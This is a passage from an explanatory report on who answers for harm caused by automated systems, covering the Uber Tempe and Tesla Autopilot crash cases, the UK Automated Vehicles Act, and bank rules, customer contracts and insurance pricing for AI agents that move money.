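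| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver took the wheel | Began to steer left |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

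Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The pause gave the driver a chance to take over, but the car did not signal that the pause had begun. The first alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to act on.

Even after the pause ended, the software did not brake hard, because it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would only make it less severe. Braking at the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 17 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more, so removing the pause alone would have helped only a little.

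Volvo built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, an independent test on a closed track also found that the standard car would avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

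### One driver and no second check

While the car was moving on public roads, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that a driver watching the road could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the last bend. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

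It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the inattention that sets in when people watch a system that rarely fails. Each car had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings. Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but it could not say how many recordings it had checked, so how common the violations were is unknown.

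About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining driver had to record unusual events as well as watch the road, though a tablet had made the recording easier. The driver became more important each time Uber weakened or removed another safeguard, whether Volvo's braking, the software's own hard braking or the second person. After the crash, Uber restored the second person, kept Volvo's braking on and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

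The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The decision on criminal charges went first to Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, because the local office had worked with Uber before. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen, and returned the case to the local office.

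Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone, and that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

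The settlement ended the family's claim and the plea avoided a trial, so no court decided how to divide responsibility between Uber and its driver. The prosecutor did not explain why the company's conduct was not criminal.

### A jury divides the fault

A Florida jury divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to keep watching. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

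In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the harm at $129 million, according to Reuters (2025). Tesla owed about $42.6 million of that plus $200 million in punitive damages, a total of about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant, so the judgment did not require him to pay his share, about $86 million.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three more features that the plaintiffs argued the car should have had: geofencing, which would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road; a camera to check that he was watching; and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Geofencing is a built-in limit, the camera is a check on the human supervisor, and automatic braking would have acted when McGee did not.

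The Chamber objects that none of the three features was standard in 2019, and that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance. It also warns that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms, the same worry that led Uber to add its one-second pause. These objections are serious. The one about the accelerator is especially so, because it is uncertain whether any of the features would have worked while a driver was overriding the system.

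The brief is weaker where it treats the need for driver monitoring as hindsight. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash the year before, the NTSB recommended that six makers of similar systems find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. The industry had therefore been told about the problem two years before McGee's crash, though the recommendation doesn't prove that a car without a camera was defective under Florida law.

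In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the case as pending in August 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla (2025) had asked the trial judge for larger cuts. The amounts below are calculated from those requests and the jury's division of fault.

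| Possible result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.6m | $200m | $243m |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $128m | $170m |
| Punitive damages no higher than Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85m |
| Same limit, with total harm reduced to $69m | $22.8m | $22.8m | $46m |
| Judgment reversed in Tesla's favour | None | None | None |

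Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries. This jury did mostly blame the driver, but it did not accept that his fault excused the company.

### Who answers under the UK Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* tries to settle who is responsible for a self-driving vehicle before a crash happens. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who sits in an authorised vehicle and could control it, but is not doing so because the self-driving feature is on. That person will not be criminally liable for how the vehicle drives. According to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", which every authorised vehicle must have and which appears on a public register. The user remains liable as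 a driver in other respects, such as making sure the vehicle is insured.

Responsibility can return to the user in two ways. Someone who takes control is no longer a user-in-charge, because the definition covers only people who are not controlling the vehicle. The vehicle can also issue a "transition demand", which tells the user to take over within a set period. The user keeps the immunity until that period ends, then loses it even if they have not taken over. The vehicle must give the user enough time to prepare and must cope safely if the user does not respond.

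Suppose, for illustration, that a vehicle gives its user ten seconds to take over. The user is not liable if the vehicle runs a red light after six seconds, but could be committing an offence if it does so after twelve. Under such a rule, the alert in Tempe could not have moved responsibility to anyone, because it came a fifth of a second before impact.

Much of this is not yet in force. The official text on legislation.gov.uk, updated to 12 June 2026, marks the chapter on users-in-charge as "prospective", so the immunity had not taken effect by then. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services came first, and most of it took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

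### Fleets with no driver

A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge. The UK Act therefore requires a second responsible body, a licensed operator, to detect and respond to problems during the journey, as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. Both the operator and the self-driving entity must be of good repute and have the money and competence to meet their duties.

Nobody in the vehicle can be blamed, but the self-driving entity and the operator could still blame each other. If a taxi stops on a railway crossing and stays there for five minutes because no one in the control room noticed, the self-driving entity has to explain why it stopped and the operator has to explain the delay. One company may hold both roles, which removes the dispute but makes that company responsible for both failures.

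In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. There was no safety driver to investigate, so attention went to the software and to what the company had told regulators. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, which was for the report rather than for how the taxi drove.

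### Can a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that this search for a responsible party can fail. People are usually considered responsible for what a machine does if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can develop behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It would be unfair to blame either for that behaviour, and the machine itself cannot be blamed in any useful sense. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

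His argument applies especially well to RL agents that explore, such as the BCOOLER cooling agent. These agents learn partly by making mistakes, so a mistake is not necessarily evidence that an engineer was careless.

The most direct reply is that people need to foresee only the kind of mistake, not the exact one. Uber did not know that its car would misclassify Herzberg on that road, but it knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. This reply depends on how broadly the kind is described, because it is always foreseeable that software may make an error, but almost never that it will mistake a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle and then a bicycle. A fair description has to be specific enough that someone could have taken a precaution against the mistake. In Tempe, several people could have done so, for instance by having the software keep an object's earlier positions or by leaving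 a second person in the car.

The choices that the NTSB criticised in Uber's software were also design rules, not unexpected behaviour learned on the road. The Tempe crash is therefore a poor example of Matthias's gap. A better example would be an agent that retrains every day and, despite careful testing by the company, causes harm through a strategy that no test had revealed. None of the trading, software or vehicle accidents covered so far clearly fits that description.

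Another reply is that liability does not have to depend on blame, since a legislature can require someone to pay whether or not they did anything wrong. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then seek the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to prove that a programmer was careless. Employers are similarly liable for their employees' mistakes.

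This fills the gap in compensation but not necessarily the one Matthias described, which concerns fairness. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people who suffer harm often want to see a culprit punished as well as receive compensation. If no one deserves punishment, they may blame someone who doesn't deserve it. That is a reason to decide who answers for a system before it causes harm, when no one is looking for a culprit.

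### The person who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed for a failure than that no one will be. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technological system by absorbing the blame for a failure over which the operator had little control. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly in a confusing situation after the autopilot disconnected.

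Vasquez fits this description in part. Hers was the only conviction over a crash to which decisions by her employer, Uber, had contributed, and she had to take over from the software in an emergency with almost no warning. But she was not a purely nominal supervisor, because she could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road, and she chose to watch a phone for a third of the drive. It is fairer to say that she failed at a task she could have done at any given moment, but which people predictably do badly over many hours. Her ability to do the task justifies holding her responsible, and the predictability of the failure justifies holding Uber responsible too.

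In *Benavides*, by contrast, the driver's greater fault did not protect the company from liability. The two outcomes are hard to compare directly because one case was a criminal prosecution of a driver and the other a civil claim against a manufacturer, with different standards of proof. Still, they suggest that a human supervisor protects a company less reliably before a civil jury than one might expect from Elish's argument.

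Elish's argument does not require that operators never face blame, because a company can still discipline a reviewer who ignored a clear warning. This responds to the objection that operators who never face blame may stop paying attention, as the earlier calculation of reviewers' incentives suggests.

### How people divide blame in experiments

In experiments reported in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked ordinary people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second one that could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

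That is close to what happened in Tempe, where the software misread the scene and the driver was not watching. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too mildly to faulty software, and that leaving safety standards to juries could therefore be a mistake.

By contrast, *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found that people judged a crash more severely when the automation caused it than when the human driver did, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. Both findings can be true, because people may judge a machine especially harshly when it fails by itself but shift blame to the human when the human has also made a mistake. If so, adding a supervisor can reduce the blame on a company's software without making the software safer.

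A more recent mock-juror experiment concerns doctors, but it bears directly on approval. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues described a radiologist who was sued after missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to find against the radiologist if an AI had spotted the problem than if it had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI was wrong weakened this effect.

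A reviewer who expects to be judged in this way has a reason to agree with the agent. If both are wrong, the reviewer was not alone in the mistake, but a mistaken override looks worse because the correct answer was on the screen. To counter this, an organisation investigating an override could look at all the reviewer's overrides, including those that prevented a loss, and at how often the agent had been wrong in similar cases.

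All three experiments used short written stories, whereas jurors in *Benavides* heard evidence and arguments from both sides. They assigned the company a third of the fault even though the driver had plainly been careless. This verdict is a reason not to treat the experiments as forecasts of what a real jury will do, though one verdict cannot refute them.

### From the road to a company's own operations

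The UK rule on transition demands would work well inside a company. If the cash-machine agent alerts the planner at 7.59 p.m., the planner should not be responsible for the orders that go out at 8. A written rule could make planners responsible only after they have received a noticeable alert and had a minimum time to respond, perhaps 20 minutes. Until then, the team that runs the agent would be responsible, and the agent would need a safe default, such as repeating last week's order.

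The Act's division of responsibility between two bodies is also easy to copy. One manager could be accountable for how the agent behaves and another for how people monitor it, so that neither can blame an unnamed "human in the loop".

A firm that logs its reviewers' approvals but never reads the logs makes the same mistake as Uber did with its unwatched recordings. Uber also made the mistake of weakening several safeguards for separate reasons while relying more and more on one person. Before a company cuts reviewers or relaxes automatic limits, it should therefore check whether it has already weakened the other safeguard.

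Other parts of these cases depend on traffic and product law. Vasquez faced a criminal charge because a person died on a public road, but a planner who approves a bad cash order is very unlikely to face one. Tesla owed damages to strangers under Florida's rules on defective products, while losses from a bank's own agent often fall on the bank itself or on customers with whom it has a contract.

A company also cannot give its staff the immunity that Parliament can give a user-in-charge. It can promise not to discipline a reviewer who had no real chance to act, but that promise does not bind a court or a regulator. Financial rules make some bank managers personally accountable regardless of company policy.

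## Bank rules, customer contracts and insurance for AI agents

Banks already have rules for some of the questions that courts had to decide about cars, such as which manager is accountable for a failure and when a customer gets money back. The example of a wrong payment shows how much difference a clerk's approval makes under those rules.

Suppose a UK bank uses an RL agent to decide whether and when to resend payments that seem to have failed. The agent's reward penalises late payments. One afternoon, another bank's confirmations arrive an hour late. The agent treats a customer's £20,000 payment to a builder as failed and sends it again, so the builder receives £40,000. In one version, a clerk approves the second payment because the screen marks the first as failed. In the other, the agent sends it without approval.

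### One duplicate payment, with and without a clerk

The customer is in the same position either way. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a UK bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. The customer authorised one payment, and the clerk cannot authorise another on the customer's behalf. The bank can ask the builder to return the extra £20,000, but it bears the loss if the money has gone.

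Approval matters much more to the clerk, who has to explain it. The Financial Conduct Authority's conduct rules cover most bank staff and require "due skill, care and diligence", so a clerk who approves payments without looking at them could breach the rules. Punishing the clerk for this approval would be harsh, because the clerk saw the same wrong status as the agent.

If the bank bought the agent, it may try to recover the £20,000 from the supplier, but such claims often fail because of the contract. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that AI providers often disclaim consequential damages, meaning indirect losses from a fault. The supplier could also argue that the clerk should have caught the error. That argument fails if nobody had to approve the payment, unless the contract required the bank to keep an approver.

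The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, requires a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can penalise the manager personally if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A regulator would be unlikely to bring such a case over one duplicate payment, but it might over several thousand.

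If clerks reviewed the agent's decisions, the manager would have to show that they had enough time and information to catch errors. Without clerks, the focus would be on the limits on the agent, how the bank tested it and who could stop it. Those tests should have included late confirmations, which are routine in payments.

This duty would remain even if the bank bought the agent from a supplier. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system in 2018. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its supplier properly. The case involved no AI, but a manager who relied on a supplier's assurances about an agent could face the same criticism.

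| | A clerk approves the second payment | The agent sends it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Gets a refund | Gets a refund |
| Clerk | Has to explain the approval | Has nothing to explain |
| Senior manager | Has to show that clerks could catch errors | Has to show that limits, tests and monitoring were adequate |
| Bank | Bears whatever it cannot recover | Bears whatever it cannot recover |
| Supplier | Can point to the clerk's mistake | Can do so only if the contract required approval |

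### What current guidance requires

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, proposed 12 "sound practices" for AI on 10 June 2026. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists board oversight and an accountability framework among the organisation-wide practices. The practices for managing an AI system during its life include human oversight, risk assessment and performance management. The final report followed in October, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes it as a framework to help institutions strengthen their AI governance.

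The practices are voluntary. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a presentation given in July, describes them as a reference for boards and senior managers and says they are not intended to set an international standard. A regulator could not fine the example bank simply for departing from them, but a senior manager who ignored well-known guidance would find it harder to argue that the steps taken were reasonable.

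In April 2026, US federal banking agencies issued new guidance, SR 26-2, on model risk, which is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Hsu, a former acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, and colleagues point out that the guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI. A model that estimates loan losses could therefore face more detailed expectations than an agent that moves money. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to the payment agent, because an RL policy that only chooses when to retry may look more like a conventional model. Banks have to operate safely either way. Hsu and colleagues worry that a serious accident could lead regulators to adopt crude rules before anyone has agreed how to describe these agents.

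The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for uses that it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are mainly assessing people's creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the creditworthiness category. The oversight duties would not cover an agent that retries payments, because that use is not listed, but they probably would cover an RL agent that set individuals' credit limits by judging how likely they were to repay.

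Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The degree of oversight depends on the risk and on how autonomous the system is, so a bank could comply without someone approving each decision. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

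These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit scoring. The delay would not affect the payment agent.

### The dispute over the human in the loop

Some financial officials doubt that human approval is much of a safeguard. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale shaped the recommendations on oversight in the FSB's consultation a few weeks later.

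The payment example helps explain their position. If the agent proposes 3,000 retries a day and each takes a minute to review, the bank needs 50 hours of clerks' time a day. Even with that review, the clerk would still have approved the builder's second payment. Using another AI to monitor the agent is much cheaper, but a monitor that reads the same late confirmations will make the same mistake.

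Bank of America, by contrast, wants a person to approve money leaving a customer's account, Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Payments warrant different treatment from cooling settings because the moment before the money leaves may be the last easy chance to stop a mistake. Recovering the money later depends on whoever received it. As at the cooling plants, reviewers may also notice problems that no written limit covers.

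Overall accountability gives a manager reasons to choose good controls, which can include approval, but it does not itself stop a payment. Knight Capital's chief executive was accountable for its trading controls, yet they failed. The officials are probably right that requiring approval for everything is a poor default, but there is still a strong case for requiring it for a small number of large or irreversible payments.

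If the bank required approval only for retries above £10,000, and there were 60 a day, the reviews would take an hour a day. The builder's payment would be among them, but to catch the error the clerk would need a source of information other than the agent's, such as a direct check with the receiving bank. Software could also hold any second payment with the same payee, amount and reference until the receiving bank confirmed that the first had failed. This limit would prevent the mistake without a clerk, but only if the bank had anticipated it.

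### Checking whether a clerk really reviews payments

If the bank keeps its clerks, the senior manager needs evidence that they do more than click "approve". Hsu and colleagues propose testing this by using response times, edit and rejection rates, and planted errors. They would also check whether the screen names the specific account or record the action will affect.

Banks can use response times to detect careless review, but a typical time is not very useful. If it takes at least ten seconds to open a payment's history, a clerk who approves in three seconds cannot have read it. The bank should therefore count the approvals that took less time than opening the history. Slow approvals are less informative, because the clerk may have been doing something else.

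Rejection and edit rates are hard to interpret when the agent makes few errors. Suppose one retry in 1,000 is wrong and clerks catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones. In a month with 2,000 approvals, the bank should expect 1.6 correct rejections, and there is about a 20 per cent chance of none. A month without rejections could mean that clerks have stopped checking or that few errors came up.

A bank that plants errors among the approvals knows how many there are, so it can measure the share its clerks catch. It needs to plant enough of them to get a precise estimate. If clerks catch 16 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between 56 and 94 per cent. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent. Adding 100 planted errors to 2,000 monthly approvals would increase the clerks' work by about 5 per cent.

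The type of planted error matters as much as the number. Clerks might catch every misspelt payee and still miss every duplicate caused by a late confirmation. If even careful clerks miss those duplicates, the bank should change the screen or add a limit instead of retraining the clerks.

Hsu and colleagues propose recording the results in an "Agent Reliability Profile", which describes what one deployed agent may do, under which controls, and how well the bank has tested this. An "asserted" profile draws only on the bank's own documents and settings. The bank tests the agent for a "validated" profile, and an independent assessor tests it for a "verified" one. A bank whose policy says "a clerk approves every retry", but which has never tested the clerks, has only an asserted profile. The difference could matter a good deal to a senior manager who has to prove they took reasonable steps.

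A profile is valid for a limited time, and certain changes void it earlier, such as giving the agent a riskier type of action, removing an important control, or changing the model in a way that could alter the behaviour tested. This is difficult for RL agents that keep learning, because a bank that retrained its payment agent every night might need to repeat some tests every morning. The bank would then have a reason to retrain less often. The proposal is a working draft from September 2026, and banks have not yet shown that better profiles lead to fewer losses.

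### When the agent belongs to the customer

A bank can more easily deny responsibility when the agent is not its own. Some people now let an outside AI assistant log in to their accounts and make payments. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or a thief may take it over. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* says who absorbs the loss is still an open question for banks, even though Mastercard already lets approved agents make card payments.

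In October 2026 several large US banks restricted such agents. Albu reports that Citi did not let them log in or make transactions, although customers could share read-only information through certain providers. Bank of America planned to keep its restrictions until it had worked out who would be liable for payments an AI authorised. The banks also had a financial reason for the restrictions. They had told regulators that agents might move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would cost the banks money.

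In November, banks addressed AI agents in their customer contracts. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citi's new online terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act if the customer gave it access. The customer bears the loss even if someone hacks the agent. These terms are consistent with Citi's October ban because a bank cannot always tell an agent from a person using the same password.

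The same report names PNC and Citizens as banks that joined the trend, but the evidence on PNC is mixed. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) says only that PNC restricted unauthorised transfers and payments by AI. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for accidents too. He has a point, because developers can reduce an agent's errors far more easily than its users can. But developers are not parties to the contract between a bank and its customer, so a customer who pays for an error has to seek compensation from the developer separately.

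Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, a summary of its terms, says that from 24 November 2026 the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The Korea Daily reports that the bank accepts no duty to check whether the agent's instructions are valid or within the limits the customer set. It also notes an exception where consumer protection law applies.

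One clause makes customers who let another person use their accounts responsible for what that person does, including through Wells Fargo's AI-powered tools. Under the summary, the customer is responsible if a brother with access tells the bank's assistant to pay the wrong company. The summary does not state who bears the loss if the brother gives the right instruction and the assistant carries it out wrongly. That error would be much more like the builder's duplicate payment, and the bank would have a weak case for passing the loss on to the customer.

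### The limits that US consumer law sets

The exception matters because a bank cannot use a contract to take away protections that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers. Regulation E, which implements the Act, limits what a customer loses through an unauthorised transfer. When a thief uses stolen login details to take $3,000, the customer loses at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of discovering it. Reporting later can raise the limit to $500, and the customer can lose much more if they wait over 60 days after receiving a statement that shows the theft.

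These limits do not normally cover transfers by someone the customer gave access to. Backbase's *AI in banking*, a software vendor's article, gives the example of a person who lends a friend a payment card to buy a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla, the bank doesn't have to refund the money. Under Regulation E, this changes once the customer tells the bank that the friend no longer has permission. Someone who stops using an AI agent should therefore tell the bank as well as delete the app.

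An agent that misreads an instruction looks more like the friend than a thief, so the customer might have to bear the whole $3,000. The comparison is imperfect because the exclusion refers to a "person", which software is not. A court might treat the company that runs the agent as the person with access, or decide that the customer used a tool to make the transfer. Either reading would favour the bank. The customer could reply that an agent which broke a clear limit, such as "never pay more than $100", had no authority to make the payment. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer law.

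Citi's reported clause on hacked agents is the most open to challenge. The customer gave access to the agent's provider, not to the thief who broke in, and the official commentary on Regulation E treats transfers by someone who obtained access through fraud or robbery as unauthorised. If a court accepted this argument, the clause could not raise a consumer's loss from $50 to $3,000. The clause might still bind businesses, because Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold for personal, family or household purposes. Regulation E also excludes most wire transfers.

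PYMNTS reported on 8 December 2026, in *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, that California was also examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents onto customers.

Bank of America's preference for human approval would also affect who pays for mistakes. If customers have to tap "yes" before an outside agent's payment leaves their account, they will catch some mistakes. The tap is also good evidence that the customer authorised the payment, so it will be harder to get the money back when a mistake gets through. Customers who receive many such requests are likely to develop approval fatigue, as developers do with coding agents. A bank that relies on the tap in a dispute should have to show what the screen displayed.

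### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance could cover losses that remain with a bank, a developer or a customer. Xu and colleagues find that existing cyber and software policies mostly address data breaches, outages and professional errors, and that few suit an agent that takes a wrong action. A bank's professional indemnity policy might cover the builder's duplicate payment, depending on the policy's wording. Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. The insurer and the policyholder can't be sure what such a policy covers until someone makes a claim.

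Insurers have begun to state more clearly whether they cover losses caused by AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would seldom matter for a wrong payment. An RL agent that retries payments may not count as generative AI anyway. Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for some losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected.

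### Pricing an agent's mistakes from its records

Insurers find such cover difficult to price because they have hardly any past claims to learn from. Xu and colleagues propose "trace-economic underwriting", which estimates losses from the trace, the record of each action an agent takes. They price a particular customer, task and trace together because a model that is harmless in a test can cause ruinous losses in a payments department.

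Their software first sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It scores each action for how much damage it could do, how uncertain its effects are, how late it comes in the run, and how clearly one could attribute a loss to it. It multiplies the weighted total by a score for irreversibility, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. The scores for the whole run, together with the customer's circumstances, give the chance and size of a loss. The expected claim is

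L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)].

Here p is the chance of a loss and S its size. D is the deductible, which the customer pays first, and C is the most the insurer will pay. The customer also pays a share ρ of the rest, and v is a discount for losses that are hard to attribute to the agent.

For example, a £200,000 payment might have a 0.1 per cent chance of going to the wrong place. With a deductible of £50,000 and a limit of £100,000, the insured part of the loss is £100,000. If v is 0.8 and ρ is 0.1, the expected claim is 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.9 × £100,000 = £72.

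Under this method, the bank should request human review when the review would reduce the expected claim by more than it costs. If a clerk's check costs £2 and prevents half of such losses, it saves £36, so the bank should request it. Xu and colleagues object to keeping human review as "a default liability shield" where it does little to reduce losses.

Applied literally, the rule would leave the builder's £20,000 duplicate unchecked, because the loss is below the deductible and a check would save the insurer nothing. The bank bears the full loss, so the same 0.1 per cent risk costs it £20 on average, and a £2 check that halved the risk would be well worth making. A bank that let its insurer decide when to call a clerk would therefore review too few small and medium payments, so it should count its uninsured losses as well.

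### How well the pricing worked

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated runs and 1,000 real runs by coding agents. They assigned the real runs to customer types and estimated the losses with their own rules, using 31 public cases to guide the amounts. In an expert audit of 300 of these estimates, 295 passed unchanged.

| Test (Xu and colleagues) | Comparison | With traces |
|---|---|---|
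| Average pricing error, simulated runs | $17,700 with one price per product | $569 |
| Real coding runs sent for review, for the same protection against large losses | 51.3% with a panel of AI reviewers | 18.8% |
| Simulated runs worth insuring when large losses are expensive to cover | 51.5% with no intervention | 67.5% |
| Real coding runs worth insuring under the same condition | 83.6% with no intervention | 83.9% |

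The fall in pricing error is less impressive than it looks. The researchers measured error against losses that their rules had calculated from the customer, the task and the trace, so a price based on the same information was bound to be close to those losses. They also used the trace of the finished run, which an insurer does not have when it quotes a price, so in practice the insurer would have to rely on traces from earlier runs.

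The more useful result is that the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of runs fell by 72 per cent, to about $3,100, when traces determined which real runs to review. Better pricing without review left these large losses unchanged, because paying a premium only moves a loss to someone else. Insurance can even increase losses if an insured bank checks less carefully, which is one reason policies have deductibles.

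These are estimates of what review would have achieved, since no clerk reviewed the runs. The risk score separated failed coding runs from successful ones only moderately well. Given one of each, it would rank the failed run as riskier about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A neural network reached 68 per cent, but Xu and colleagues preferred a score that a customer or claims adjuster could inspect. Only 41 of the 1,000 real runs had a financial customer profile, and those were also coding tasks, so the results are weak evidence of what payment errors would cost.

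Insurers also have to cover their losses in bad years, so the method adds a charge to the premium based on the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. For a rare claim of fixed size, that average is twenty times the expected claim, so even a modest charge can make up most of the price. At the highest charge tested, premiums covered the simulated insurer's claims and administrative costs 79.8 per cent of the time, up from 4.5 per cent without the charge, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

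Selling more policies does not remove the risk of a faulty update that hits every customer at once. Suppose such an update has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year and raises the average claim from $100 to $10,000. The expected cost is $199 per customer, but the standard deviation stays at about $985 no matter how many customers the insurer has. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support to manage this risk.

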